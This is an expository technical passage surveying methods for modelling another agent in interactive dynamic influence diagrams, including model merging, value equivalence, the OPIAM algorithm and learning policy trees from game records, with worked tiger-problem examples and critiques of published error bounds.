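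Doshi and Zeng's discriminative model update (DMU), from 2009, avoids generating the duplicates. It compares the solved trees, including their continuations after each observation, and updates a belief only if doing so leads to a behaviour that the next model node does not already have. In the example, it would create three candidates for the second step instead of creating 12 and discarding nine. DMU is exact and leaves the smallest set of candidates that still contains every behaviour on the original list.

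The comparison takes a lot of computation because it needs whole trees. Each tree has $|\Omega_j|^{T-1}$ paths, or 78,125 with five observations and eight steps.

### Comparing only the first part of each tree

A program can avoid most of this work by comparing two trees for a few steps and then comparing the beliefs that *j* holds at that point. If the beliefs are nearly the same, *j* will probably act in the same way from then on. The usual measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

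$$D(b\,\|\,b') = \sum_s b(s)\,\ln\frac{b(s)}{b'(s)},$$

which is zero when the two beliefs are identical. In a method that Zeng, Doshi and others published in 2011, the program merges two candidates if their trees match down to depth *q* and no pair of beliefs at that depth diverges by more than a chosen tolerance, ε.

To choose *q*, they used the fact that random changes in the state make old differences of opinion less relevant. If every transition mixes the states by at least a rate γ, each step multiplies the divergence by at most 1 − γ. The depth is then the number of steps needed to bring the starting divergence down to ε:

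$$q = \min\left\{T,\ \max\left\{0,\ \left\lfloor \frac{\ln\left(\varepsilon / D(b_0\,\|\,b_0')\right)}{\ln(1-\gamma)} \right\rfloor\right\}\right\}$$

With γ = 0.5, a starting divergence of 0.16 falls to 0.01 in four steps. The formula fails in the tiger problem because the tiger stays put while the agents listen, so γ is 0 and the denominator is ln 1 = 0. The researcher then has to choose a depth by hand.

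In *Improved Use of Partial Policies for Identifying Behavioral Equivalence*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2012) let each path stop at its own depth, so *q* is now only an upper limit. The program first checks the beliefs and stops following the path if they are within ε. Otherwise it compares the next actions, rejects the merger if they differ, and moves on to the next observation if they match.

If two candidates start at beliefs of 0.5 and 0.6, their divergence is 0.020. This is above ε = 0.01, so the program compares their first actions, and both listen. After a growl on the left, the beliefs are 0.85 and 0.895. Their divergence is 0.0095, which is below ε, so the program stops following that path. After a growl on the right, the beliefs are 0.15 and 0.209, and their divergence is 0.0115, so the program continues.

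This example also shows a gap in the reasoning of Zeng and colleagues, who justify stopping early because the divergence tends to shrink over time. A surprising observation can increase it. If *j* hears a growl on the right just after the program has stopped following the left-hand path, the beliefs return to 0.5 and 0.6 and the divergence to 0.020, twice the tolerance. This does no harm here, because both candidates have the careful tree anyway. Starting beliefs of 0.77 and 0.80, however, cause a wrong forecast. They diverge by only 0.003, so the program merges the candidates without comparing any actions, but after two growls on the right the first candidate opens the left door and the second listens. If the tiger is equally likely to be on either side, *j* hears those growls 37% of the time. In a three-step game the wrong forecast concerns *j*'s last action, which cannot affect *i*, but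 the same mistake earlier in a longer game could.

The method does come with an error bound. Let $q_L$ be the depth at which the shortest path stopped. Pinsker's inequality limits the total difference between two beliefs with divergence ε to √(2ε), and the payoff that the merger can misstate is then at most

$$(R_j^{\max} - R_j^{\min})\,(T - q_L)\,\sqrt{2\varepsilon}.$$

For an eight-step tiger game with $q_L$ = 3 and ε = 0.2, the bound is 110 × 5 × 0.63, or about 348, while payoffs over five steps can differ by at most 550. The bound also covers only *j*'s payoff, so *i* could lose a great deal from a wrong forecast that barely reduces *j*'s.

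The measured results are better than the bound. Zeng and colleagues simulated 1,000 games for each setting and found that *i*'s average reward approached that of exact merging as they tightened ε. They then tuned the methods to earn similar rewards and compared running times in seconds:

| Problem | Steps | Exact merging (DMU) | Partial trees, equal depth | Partial trees, path by path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
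| Tiger | 8 | 1.3 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Tiger | 20 | not solved | 3.1 | 2.49 |
| UAV, 3 × 3 | 8 | 161 | 27 | 19 |
| UAV, 3 × 3 | 20 | not solved | 98 | 76 |
| UAV, 3 × 3 | 25 | not solved | not solved | 132 |
| UAV, 5 × 5 | 4 | 19.3 | 9.8 | 7.9 |
| UAV, 5 × 5 | 8 | not solved | not solved | 60 |

Most of the gain comes from comparing partial trees. Letting paths stop separately adds a further 20 to 45% in the rows where both versions finished, and it matters most on the larger grid. In every simulated game, however, the researchers drew *j*'s true model from *i*'s belief, so the experiments measure the loss from merging only when the list contains the true model. *Approximating behavioral equivalence for scaling solutions of I-DIDs* (Zeng, Doshi and colleagues, 2016) is a later journal article on approximations of this kind.

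### Merging candidates that are worth the same to the subject agent

Behavioural equivalence keeps two candidates separate even if the difference between them has no effect on *i*. Conroy and colleagues proposed merging such candidates. Two candidates are value equivalent if *i*'s optimal policy has the same expected value whichever of them is in the model node, with the other candidates unchanged. A looser version allows the two values to differ by up to ε. Candidates with identical trees always pass this test, so the resulting set is never larger than the one DMU produces. They report that it can be less than half the size in a five-step tiger game.

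Conroy and colleagues give the example of a three-step tiger game with two trees for *j*. In one, *j* opens a door after two growls on the same side, and in the other it opens a door after a different pair of sequences. *i*'s policy is the same for both trees. Conroy and colleagues present its expected value as the same too, but the four path values they print add up to 1.31 for one tree and 1.37 for the other, so the pair would pass only the looser test.

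A more serious problem is that two candidates can have equal value but require different best responses. Consider a chase that lasts one step. The fugitive goes either north or south, and the chaser earns 50 for capturing it by choosing the same direction or loses 5 by choosing the other. The chaser expects 50 whether it knows the fugitive will go north or knows it will go south. If these are the only two candidates, they are value equivalent, and the program keeps one of them, say the northbound fugitive, with all the weight. The diagram then gives an expected value of 50. With both candidates at equal weight it would have given 22.5, which is what the chaser will actually earn on average. In a longer chase, the chaser would also disregard any sign that the fugitive had gone south.

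Conroy and colleagues state that merging within ε changes the value of *i*'s solution by at most ε. The chase is a counterexample, since ε is 0 and the value changes by 27.5. The test compares diagrams containing one candidate or the other, but the program starts from a diagram containing both.

It is also impractical to compute what *i* can earn against each candidate, because the program would have to solve the diagram it is trying to shrink. Conroy and colleagues instead estimate this value from records of past games. They multiply the frequency of each of *i*'s policy paths by the total reward on that path, then add up the results. They do this separately for each type of behaviour by *j*, using policy trees learned from the same records. The estimate equals the value of *i*'s best policy only if *i* was already playing that policy in the recorded games.

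On the 5 × 5 UAV grid they met this condition by solving the problem first. With a horizon of five, they computed *i*'s policy with DMU and ran it for up to 2,000 games to produce the records. With enough records, value equivalence earned slightly more than DMU over 200 test runs. They attribute this to DMU weighting every distinct behaviour equally. A planner with the correct weights cannot do worse on average than one with fewer candidates, so the advantage must come from the weights or from chance. DMU could not solve the problem at seven steps, while value equivalence could solve it at up to ten. But the records for the longer horizons came from an approximate solution of the same problem, computed by comparing partial trees, so this result depends on that earlier solution.

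The method is easier to justify where records already exist. Conroy and colleagues took replays of human games of StarCraft, a strategy game, and extracted fights between two groups of three units. Value equivalence removed about 20 to 30% of the learned behaviours, which was enough to solve a seven-step diagram that exceeded the computer's memory under DMU. With ε at 0.3, the results became erratic because the program had merged behaviours that *i* needed to distinguish. Conroy, Zeng and Tang then presented a way to approximate the value equivalence test in *Approximating Value Equivalence in Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams Using Behavioral Coverage*.

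### When no candidate fits

Each of these methods can only remove behaviours from the expert's list, and a list made by varying *j*'s starting belief has systematic gaps. The gambler from the first section, who listens once and then opens the door opposite the growl, is not among the seven behaviours in the three-step game. To open the right door after one growl on the left, *j* must start with a belief above 0.9, and to open the left door after one growl on the right, it must start with a belief below 0.1. No belief satisfies both conditions, so the expert cannot add the gambler by listing more starting beliefs.

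If *j*'s true behaviour is missing from *i*'s list, Bayes' rule may give no answer. Suppose *i* hears doors perfectly, so a creak means *j* opened a door and silence means it listened. *i*'s list contains the careful tree and the listener, but *j* is the gambler. At the second step *j* opens the right door and *i* hears a creak from the right. Under both candidates, *j* would listen at this step, so both give the creak a probability of zero. Every product in the update is then zero, and rescaling the products to sum to one means dividing zero by zero.

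This does not happen in the standard game, because a creak can be a false alarm. The update still works, but *i* ignores the creak, as in the first section's example.

The technical requirement is the absolute continuity condition, which Kalai and Lehrer used to study learning in games. It holds if *i*'s initial belief gives positive probability to everything that can actually happen. Chen and colleagues recount Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz's proof that *i*'s weights on the candidates converge when the condition holds.

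An easy way to satisfy it is to add a candidate that chooses each action with equal probability and give it a small weight, such as 0.01. This keeps the belief update defined but does little to improve the plan. If *i* has perfect hearing, the first creak eliminates the careful tree and the listener and moves all the weight to the random candidate. From then on, *i* assigns probability one third to each of *j*'s actions, even though the gambler's behaviour is perfectly regular.

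### Replacing candidates during play

Chen and colleagues published a different approach in 2015. Their algorithm, OPIAM ("online plan, interact and adapt models"), is meant for cases where *i* repeatedly meets a *j* whose behaviour is fixed, such as the built-in opponent of a strategy game. It has a large pool of candidate models but plans against only a few at a time, which it chooses using the results of play.

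1. Give every candidate in the pool the same weight, pick a small set at random and solve *i*'s diagram with that set.
2. Play *N* games of *T* steps with the resulting policy. After each game, compute the weight of each candidate in the small set by Bayes' rule, and infer the policy path that *j* most probably followed.
3. Average each candidate's weight over the *N* games. Scale the averages so that the small set as a whole keeps the share of the pool's weight that it had before.
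4. Stop if the weights have changed by no more than a small threshold since the last round.
5. Otherwise, remove the candidate with the lowest average weight. Replace it with the candidate from the rest of the pool that best matches the inferred paths, and return to the planning step with the new set.

Averaging in the third step underuses the evidence. If each game makes the right candidate twice as likely as its only rival, averaging over ten games gives that candidate a weight of two thirds. Since *j*'s behaviour is fixed, *i* could instead multiply the evidence from all ten games, which would raise the weight to more than 99.9%.

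To measure how well a candidate *m* matches the set *H* of inferred paths, the program compares how often each action occurs at each step:

$$\delta(m) = \sum_{t}\sum_{a_j} \left|\Pr(a_j^t \mid m) - \Pr(a_j^t \mid H)\right|$$

Chen and colleagues give an example in which the candidate model is the careful tree. Over six games, *i* infers that *j* followed the path (L, GL, L, GR, L) four times, (L, GL, L, GL, OR) once and (OL, GR, L, GR, OL) once.

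| Step | Action | Share in the careful tree | Share in the inferred paths | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Listen | 1 | 5/6 | 1/6 |
| 1 | Open left | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 2 | Listen | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Listen | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| 3 | Open left | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| 3 | Open right | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/12 |

The differences add up to δ = 2/3. The program computes δ for every candidate outside the small set and brings in the one with the lowest value.

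The shares for the tree count its four leaves equally, although *j* does not reach them equally often. Two growls agree 74.5% of the time, so if the tiger is equally likely to be on either side, a *j* that follows the careful tree will open each door on 37% of third steps and listen on only 26%. Even after unlimited play and perfect inference, the true candidate would score 0.49 instead of 0. A wrong tree that also opens the left door after a growl on the left and then one on the right would score about 0.26 and be chosen over it. None of the other six behaviours that starting beliefs can produce at this horizon scores better than the true one, so the flaw may not matter if every candidate in the pool comes from a starting belief. Weighting each path by its probability would remove the flaw.

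The score also doesn't account for what *j* was reacting to. A tree that opens the door on the side where *j* heard both growls has the same shares as the careful tree, which opens the opposite door.

The guarantee is of the type known as probably approximately correct (PAC): with at least a stated probability, the error stays below a stated size. It has two parts. Let η be the largest error, at any step, in the predicted shares of *j*'s actions when the replacement stands in for the true model. The loss in *i*'s expected reward is then at most

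$$\eta\, R_i^{\max}\left[(T-1)\left(1 + 3(T-1)\,|\Omega_i|\,|\Omega_j|\right) + 1\right].$$

The second part limits η itself. It is at most δ + ε with probability at least

$$1 - \frac{|A_j|\,T}{\exp\left(2NT\left(\varepsilon / (|A_j|T)\right)^2\right)}.$$

This relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which describes how quickly the average of a random sample approaches the true average. More games make the exponential larger and bring the probability closer to one.

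Chen and colleagues assume that the true model is in the pool and, in their proof, that the inferred paths are samples of what *j* really does. The second assumption is doubtful because the program infers *j*'s path with the current diagram, which contains only the small set of candidates. Any path that none of them could follow has probability zero. If they all listen at the second step, *i* will never infer that *j* opened a door there, and so will lack the evidence that should bring the gambler into the set. The proof also requires the observed shares to approach the true model's shares as *N* grows, which they do not when the leaves are counted equally.

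The guarantees are too weak to be useful in any case. For the tiger experiments, with *T* = 6, three actions and ε = 0.15, Chen and colleagues report that about 100 games are enough for a probability of 0.9. With those values, the formula gives 1 − 16.6, which is negative and so guarantees nothing. Reaching 0.9 takes about 6,200 games. Even then, with a perfect score of δ = 0 and a maximum reward of 10, the first part allows a loss of about 2,000, whereas the total reward in a six-step tiger game lies between −600 and 60. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that errors accumulate with each replacement, making the overall bound loose. They also say that if the true model is not in the pool, the probability may not improve with more play unless absolute continuity still holds.

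The evidence for the algorithm is therefore experimental. Chen and colleagues tested it on the tiger problem with pools of 50 and 100 candidates, starting with small sets of three, five or ten. They compared OPIAM with a version that picks replacements at random, with partial-tree merging of the whole pool, and with DMU. Partial-tree merging could also update its weights between games, while DMU kept equal weights throughout. When the true model was in the pool, it usually entered the small set and gained weight, and *i*'s average reward rose. Random replacement gave uneven results. Results were similar in the UAV problem.

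OPIAM was also much faster than merging the whole pool. For an eight-step tiger game, OPIAM took 11.7 seconds and merging took 65. For a six-step UAV chase, OPIAM took 106 seconds and merging took 2,973. With four aircraft and two steps, OPIAM took 840 seconds and merging took 29,638. OPIAM was faster because it built every later model node from a set of three to ten candidates instead of 50 or 100.

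Chen and colleagues also removed the true model from the pool. Rewards in the tiger problem rose less steadily and ended lower than before, but OPIAM still did better than the alternatives. Chen and colleagues suggest that a mixture of wrong candidates can partly make up for the absence of the right one. This is their most relevant test for an unknown opponent, but it is a mild one, easier than a test against the gambler would have been. They describe all their models of *j* as influence diagrams that differ only in starting belief, so the missing opponent was presumably another rational tiger player. The three-step example shows that a player whose belief is not on the list can behave exactly like one whose belief is.

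Conroy and colleagues later changed the replacement rule to add the candidates against which *i* expects the highest reward. With five of 20 fugitives in the diagram at a time, this version earned more reward than OPIAM on the UAV grid. However, a high expected reward against a candidate is not evidence that *j* behaves like it, and the rule favours opponents that are easy to catch. Both rules draw replacements from a pool that an expert wrote in advance, so *i* will plan against the gambler only if the expert included it.

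## Learning policy trees from records of past play

If there is a record of the gambler's past play, a program can copy the gambler's policy tree from it, so no expert has to devise one. Conroy and colleagues brought this approach to I-DIDs in 2015, when they learned other agents' behaviour from replays of real-time strategy games. In 2021, Pan and colleagues set out a general procedure, with two methods for completing trees that the records only partly cover.

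Agent *i* can do without *j*'s reasons if it knows how *j* behaves. Pan and colleagues also expect real behaviour to follow tendencies. If so, the records should contain fewer patterns than an expert would get by solving a long list of decision problems. Human opponents are another reason to learn from records. In the 2017 doctoral thesis *Learning Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems*, Conroy points out that people take mental shortcuts, do not always choose the best action and may change how they think over time. A candidate model that assumes optimal choice will mispredict someone who takes shortcuts, whereas a record contains what that person did. Changes over time are a problem for both approaches.

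### Cutting the records into policy paths

A usable record lists *j*'s actions and observations in order. Conroy and colleagues print a sample from a StarCraft replay. Each row of the sample gives the time, the unit, and the unit's observation, action and reward. In one row, a Goliath (a combat unit) sees three enemies and escapes, for a reward of 0. In a later row, the same unit sees one enemy and attacks, for a reward of 1.

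The records must include *j*'s observations, which limits where they can come from. In the tiger problem, *i* hears creaks but never the growls *j* hears, so it could not compile such a record from its own games. Simulators and replay files can provide one because they log both sides.

The program forms a policy path from *T* actions and the observations between them. Pan and colleagues' algorithm leaves out the first observation because a policy tree begins with an action. If the Goliath's two rows were consecutive, its path would begin (escape, one enemy, attack), omitting the observation of three enemies that probably prompted the escape. Another of the player's units might start with one enemy in view and attack, and its path would then belong to a different tree. A player who acts consistently can therefore produce several trees.

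### Grouping the paths into trees

The program adds one path at a time. If the path agrees with an existing tree wherever the two overlap, it becomes a branch of that tree. Otherwise, it starts a new tree. The records might, for example, come from three-step tiger games in which *j* was sometimes the gambler and sometimes the careful player.

| Order | Path | Player | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (L, GL, OR, GL, L) | Gambler | Starts tree 1 |
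| 2 | (L, GR, OL, GR, L) | Gambler | Joins tree 1 |
| 3 | (L, GL, L, GL, OR) | Careful | Conflicts with tree 1 after GL, so starts tree 2 |
| 4 | (L, GR, L, GL, L) | Careful | Conflicts with tree 1 after GR, so joins tree 2 |
| 5 | (L, GL, L, GR, L) | Careful | Joins tree 2 |

Tree 2 now lacks only the action that follows two growls on the right, (L, GR, L, GR, ?). The final tree in Pan and colleagues' illustration lacks the same branch.

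The result depends on the order of the records. If path 4 comes straight after path 1, both go into tree 1 because they share only the first action. Path 2 then conflicts with tree 1 and starts tree 2, which path 3 joins. In tree 1, *j* gambles after a growl on the left and plays carefully after a growl on the right. Tree 2 has the reverse, and neither tree matches either player's behaviour.

This can distort *i*'s predictions badly. Suppose the gambler played ten of 100 recorded games and the careful player the other 90, with each player's first growls split evenly between the two sides. Each hybrid tree then accounts for five of the gambler's games and 45 of the careful player's. If *i* weights the trees by the number of games they account for, it gives each a weight of 0.5 and expects *j* to open a door at the second step half the time, when the true figure is 10%. Sorting the records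 by player before building the trees would prevent this, as long as each player keeps to one behaviour.

### Why branches are missing

A learned tree lacks any branch that no recorded game followed. Two growls disagree 25.5% of the time, so each of the careful tree's two branches where they disagree occurs in about one game in eight. After ten recorded games, there is a 47% chance that at least one of the careful tree's four branches is missing from the learned tree.

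Longer horizons greatly increase the number of games needed to see every path in a policy tree. With five observations, as in Pan and colleagues' version of the UAV problem, a three-step tree has 25 paths and a six-step tree has 3,125. Even if all the paths were equally likely, seeing every one would take about 95 games on average for the shorter tree and about 27,000 for the longer one. Unequal probabilities raise both numbers.

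The simplest way to handle incomplete trees is to discard them. Pan and colleagues objected in 2024 that this throws away real sequences of play and is feasible only with abundant data, which are seldom available. They use a neural network to generate complete trees, as a later section explains. The 2021 paper compares three ways of filling the gaps.

### Filling the gaps at random or by clustering

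The random method fills each empty node with an action drawn from the list of possible actions. The UAV problem has five actions, so the draw is right one time in five. Because the node then holds a single definite action, *i* plans as though it knew what *j* would do there. Giving every action a probability of 0.2 in the table for $A_j$ would represent *i*'s ignorance correctly, but Pan and colleagues did not include that option in their comparison.

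Clustering replaces an incomplete tree with a complete one that resembles it. The distance between two trees is the number of nodes at which their actions differ. Every complete tree starts as the centre of a cluster, or, if the records yield no complete trees, the most nearly complete ones do. Each incomplete tree joins the nearest centre. In each cluster, the tree with the smallest total distance to the other members then becomes the new centre, and the program repeats the process until the centres stop changing. Only the centres go into the model node.

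The published procedure has no step for filling the empty nodes that may remain in the final list if an incomplete tree becomes a cluster centre. Every complete tree starts as a centre, so each cluster contains exactly one complete tree. If only complete trees could be centres, the centres would never change, and the final list would be the same as if the program had discarded the incomplete trees. Pan and colleagues report that clustering took an unpredictable number of iterations, so their program presumably let incomplete trees become centres.

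The distance is also crude because it counts a different action at the root the same as a different action at one leaf. Pan and colleagues blame this disregard of timing for the method's unstable results. Missing nodes cause another problem. A biased player who starts 80% sure that the tiger is on the left has the same tree as the careful player, except after two growls on the right, when the careful player opens the left door and the biased player listens. Tree 2 in the example lacks that node. Over the nodes it does have, its distance from both complete trees is zero, so clustering has no basis for choosing between them.

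### The behavioural compatibility test

The third method keeps the recorded part of the tree and copies only the missing branch, because agents with different pasts may act alike from some point on. Pan and colleagues give the example of players who approach an enemy differently but attack in much the same way once within range. Conroy's thesis used the method on the tiger problem and StarCraft before the 2021 paper analysed it.

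1. Find the node with the missing branch, and look in the complete trees for nodes with the same action.
2. At each such node, compare how often the recorded games continued with each observation and action. Suppose $f_1$ of the $n_1$ games that reached the incomplete node continued in a certain way, and $f_2$ of $n_2$ games did so at the possible donor. The differences, summed over the observations, must stay below a threshold:

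$$\sum_{o} \left| \frac{f_1}{n_1} - \frac{f_2}{n_2} \right| < \varepsilon$$

3. Repeat the comparison for each pair of successor nodes down to the end of the tree.
4. If several donors pass, copy the missing branch from the one with the smallest difference.

In Pan and colleagues' example, *j* listens at the incomplete node, and in 4 of 10 games it then hears a growl on the left and listens again. Two complete subtrees contain the same sequence, one in 5 of 12 games and the other in 8 of 18. The differences are

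$$\left|\tfrac{4}{10} - \tfrac{5}{12}\right| = 0.017 \quad\text{and}\quad \left|\tfrac{4}{10} - \tfrac{8}{18}\right| = 0.044.$$

The first subtree is closer, so the program copies from it the branch that the incomplete tree lacks, in which *j* opens the left door after a growl on the right. The comparison has to skip the missing branch, because the incomplete tree's zero there would otherwise count as a large difference from every donor subtree.

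These counts are far too small to tell the donors apart reliably, since a change in one game can reverse the choice. If 5 of the 10 games had continued with a growl on the left, the differences would have been 0.083 and 0.056, and the program would have copied from the second subtree instead.

More records would not necessarily help, because the fractions mostly measure how often *j* hears each growl rather than how *j* behaves. The program has already put conflicting actions into separate trees, so each observation at a node leads to a single action. The fraction 4/10 is therefore the share of games in which *j* heard a growl on the left, which depends on the tiger and on *j*'s hearing. In the tree 2 example, the careful and biased trees are the possible donors. In both, *j* listens after a first growl on the right, and listens again if the second growl is on the left. If the tiger is equally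 likely to start on either side, that second growl is on the left 25.5% of the time whichever player is listening. With enough records, all the fractions approach 0.255, so the choice between opening the left door and listening is still a coin toss.

The test has its origin in the learning of automata, machines that move between states and produce a symbol at each move. *FlexFringe* (2022) describes the best-known version, an algorithm called Alergia, which merges two states only if their distributions of outgoing symbols are not significantly different. *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking* (2012) extends it to systems that respond to input actions. It imposes the same conditions as Pan and colleagues (matching labels, similar frequencies, and the same again for all successors), but its threshold depends on the number of records. In its usual form the threshold is

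$$\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_1}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_2}}\right)\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\tfrac{2}{\alpha}},$$

where α is the accepted risk of a false alarm. With α = 0.05, the thresholds for the two donors are 0.82 and 0.75, so both pass easily and the data give no reason to prefer either. A fixed ε hides this, since it is equally strict for ten records and ten thousand. Automata learners also have a better reason to compare frequencies, because the frequencies are part of what they want to learn.

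The requirement that actions match is more useful, and it becomes stricter as the number of observations grows. In the UAV problem, a node with one missing branch still has four recorded ones. A donor whose actions were unrelated to *j*'s would have only a 1 in 625 chance of matching all four. This is probably the main reason compatibility works better than random filling in the experiments.

### How much the bounds guarantee

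Pan and colleagues support the method with two bounds. The first concerns how closely the learned share of each action at a given step, $\hat{P}_t(a)$, approaches the true share, $P_t(a)$, after *N* recorded paths:

$$\Pr\left[\sum_{a} \left|\hat{P}_t(a) - P_t(a)\right| \le \eta\right] \ge 1 - |A_j|\, e^{-2NT(\eta/|A_j|)^2}$$

With five actions, *T* = 3 and an error η of 0.1, the exponent is −0.0024*N*. For 95% confidence, $5e^{-0.0024N}$ must be at most 0.05, which takes about 1,900 records.

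That number is too low. The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to every action at every step, which introduces a factor of 2*T* that the final formula omits. The formula also includes *T* in the exponent, which would be correct only if the *T* actions in one record were independent samples of the same quantity, but each record has only one action for any given step. Correcting both errors raises the requirement to about 8,000 records.

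The formula also wrongly implies that longer horizons need fewer records. For *T* = 6 it gives about 960 records, half as many as for *T* = 3, although the number of paths in the tree rises from 25 to 3,125. That is too few to cover each path even once. This happens because the formula, like OPIAM's matching score, pools *j*'s actions at each step without accounting for what *j* was reacting to. In the UAV experiments, the longer horizons needed more data.

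The second bound limits what *i* loses by planning against the learned trees. It uses the reward-loss formula that Chen and colleagues proved for OPIAM, but replaces η with ρ, the largest error in the predicted shares of *j*'s actions. With *T* = 3 and five observations for each agent, it limits the loss to $303\,\rho\,R_i^{\max}$. If ρ is 0.1, the bound allows a loss of about 30 times the maximum reward.

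With Zeng and Doshi's UAV payoffs, where the highest is 50 for a capture, that bound on the loss is 1,515. Two three-step totals can differ by at most 165, even if the chaser could score a capture at every step, so the bound is informative only if ρ is below about 0.011. By the first formula as published, that takes about 160,000 records. Lowering the bound to 10 would take about 44 million.

Those figures assume that the copied actions add no error. Pan and colleagues write ρ ≤ τ + η, where τ is the error due to copying, and keep τ below ε times the number of compatibility tests. But ε limits only the difference between frequencies in the records, and the copying error concerns an action missing from them. If the program completes the careful player's tree from the biased player's, the test can find no difference. The predicted shares at the third step are still wrong by 0.745, because *j*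 opens the left door in the 37% of games where the tree predicts that it listens.

The guarantees depend on compatible nodes leading to the same behaviour. They also require that *j* keep the same behaviour, or the same mix of behaviours, in future games as in the recorded ones, and that the records be independent samples of that behaviour. Human players who learn from their defeats violate both conditions. The tree format also requires *j* to always respond to the same history with the same action. Pan and colleagues leave players who act differently in the same belief state to future work.

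### The UAV and StarCraft experiments

The bounds guarantee little, so the case for learned trees depends on how well *i* does with them. Pan and colleagues tested this on the UAV problem, using 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 grids and horizons of three, five and six steps. They simulated games between the two aircraft, learned *j*'s trees from records of various sizes, and solved *i*'s diagram with a method that merges candidates if they choose the same action at a given step. They then averaged *i*'s reward over 100 new simulations, in which *j* followed one of the eight models that had produced the records. A later section discusses how far such averages can be trusted.

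The chaser generally earned more as the records grew. With three steps, its average reward could be negative because it had little time to intercept the fugitive. The compatibility test did best and usually varied least from run to run. Clustering did much better than random filling but was erratic on the larger grid. The compatibility test was also faster than clustering because it compares trees directly instead of regrouping them repeatedly.

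The StarCraft experiment used replays of fights between two opposing units, each lasting until at least one unit died. Pan and colleagues extracted three actions and three observations and learned trees with 81 paths for a horizon of five steps and 729 paths for seven. Across 80 competitions, *i*'s average reward rose with the number of replays when it used the compatibility test. With clustering, *i* earned less, and its reward did not rise steadily with more replays.

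Conroy and colleagues tested value equivalence on trees learned from StarCraft. The actions in these trees are attacking, standing ground and escaping, and the observation is the number of visible enemies, from zero to three. In one typical defensive tree, the unit attacks when it sees a single enemy and stands its ground when it sees none or several. A StarCraft player would recognise this as guarding a position. The program learned it without any description of what the player was trying to achieve.

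In the tests of the learned trees, however, *j* followed a policy drawn at random from those same trees. The tests could therefore show whether *i* planned well against the trees, but they would not have revealed a mistake in learning them, because the simulated *j* would have made the same mistake. The UAV experiment tests learning better, because *j* followed its original models there.

### Why learned trees could beat the exact method

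Pan and colleagues also compared the learned trees with a method they call Exact, in which *i*'s diagram contains all eight of *j*'s models, written out by hand and weighted equally. With Exact, *i* had the true model on its list and fully knew *j*'s payoffs and sensors. Even so, once there were enough records, *i* earned more using the trees completed by the compatibility test. Their explanation is that learning lets *i* concentrate on the true or most probable models.

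A one-step chase shows how large this effect can be. The chaser again earns 50 for choosing the fugitive's direction and loses 5 otherwise. Three of the fugitive's eight models send it north and five send it south, but in 80% of games the fugitive uses one of the northbound models. A chaser that weights the eight models equally goes south, expecting 5/8 × 50 − 3/8 × 5, or about 29, but on average it earns 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 5 = 6. A chaser that has learned the frequencies from records goes north and earns 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 5 = 39.

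The advantage here comes entirely from the weights. If the chaser with the eight handwritten models set its weights from the same records, it would also go north and earn 39. Pan and colleagues did not run that version, so their comparison cannot separate the benefit of learning *j*'s trees from the benefit of learning how often *j* uses each one. If *j* used its eight models equally often, the equal weights were correct, and the measured advantage must come from chance or from approximations in solving the diagrams.

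The comparison is still encouraging for someone who has records but no reliable description of *j*, because the learned trees performed nearly as well as, or better than, a method that needed far more knowledge. But the fugitives in the test were the same ones that had produced the records. The learned list omits any player whose behaviour appears in no record, just as the expert's list omitted the gambler.

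## Generating new behaviours by sampling and evolutionary search

A program can also generate policy trees that no expert wrote and no record contains. Pan and colleagues did this in their 2022 paper because hand-written decision problems tend to produce similar behaviours.

In a very small problem, *i* could list every behaviour *j* might follow. In the standard three-step tiger game, *j*'s last action cannot affect *i*, so only three of the seven action nodes matter and there are 3³ = 27 behaviours to plan against. With five steps, 15 nodes matter and there are 3¹⁵, or about 14 million, behaviours. A fugitive with five actions and four observations has 5²¹ possible three-step trees, about 5 × 10¹⁴, and in most of them it wanders aimlessly. The methods below therefore start from the trees *i* already has and use *j*'s payoffs to identify which new ones are plausible.

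### Extracting paths from the known trees

The sampling method of Pan and colleagues starts with *M* known trees and builds a matrix with a row for each tree and a column for each path that occurs in any of them. An entry is 1 if the tree contains the path and 0 if it doesn't. Their example has three trees, with actions $a_1$ to $a_3$ and observations $o_1$ and $o_2$. The table shows the matrix transposed, with paths as rows and trees as columns.

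| Path | $H_1$ | $H_2$ | $H_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ = ($a_1, o_1, a_1, o_1, a_1$) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $h_2$ = ($a_1, o_1, a_1, o_1, a_3$) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $h_3$ = ($a_1, o_1, a_1, o_2, a_1$) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $h_4$ = ($a_1, o_2, a_2, o_1, a_1$) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $h_5$ = ($a_1, o_2, a_2, o_2, a_1$) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $h_6$ = ($a_1, o_2, a_1, o_1, a_1$) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $h_7$ = ($a_1, o_2, a_1, o_2, a_1$) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
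| $h_8$ = ($a_1, o_2, a_1, o_2, a_2$) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The program then looks for a set of linearly independent paths, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. It finds them by Gaussian elimination, the standard procedure for solving simultaneous equations. Pan and colleagues select $h_1$, $h_6$ and $h_8$, which give the matrix

$$F = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

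The other five columns follow from these three; for instance, $h_3 = h_1 + h_6$ and $h_7 = h_6 - h_8$. Pan and colleagues treat the selected paths as the representative features of *j*'s behaviour and require every new tree to contain them.

In the example, the selected paths determine every action except the one after $o_1$ and then $o_2$. The program can fill this gap with any of three actions, and none of the resulting trees is on the original list. If it chooses $a_1$, the new tree matches $H_1$ after a first $o_1$ and $H_3$ after a first $o_2$.

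However, all three known trees contain $h_3$, which puts $a_1$ in that gap. The elimination dropped $h_3$ because its column is the sum of two others and so is not needed to rebuild the matrix. But $h_3$ is the path on which *i*'s known trees for *j* agree most.

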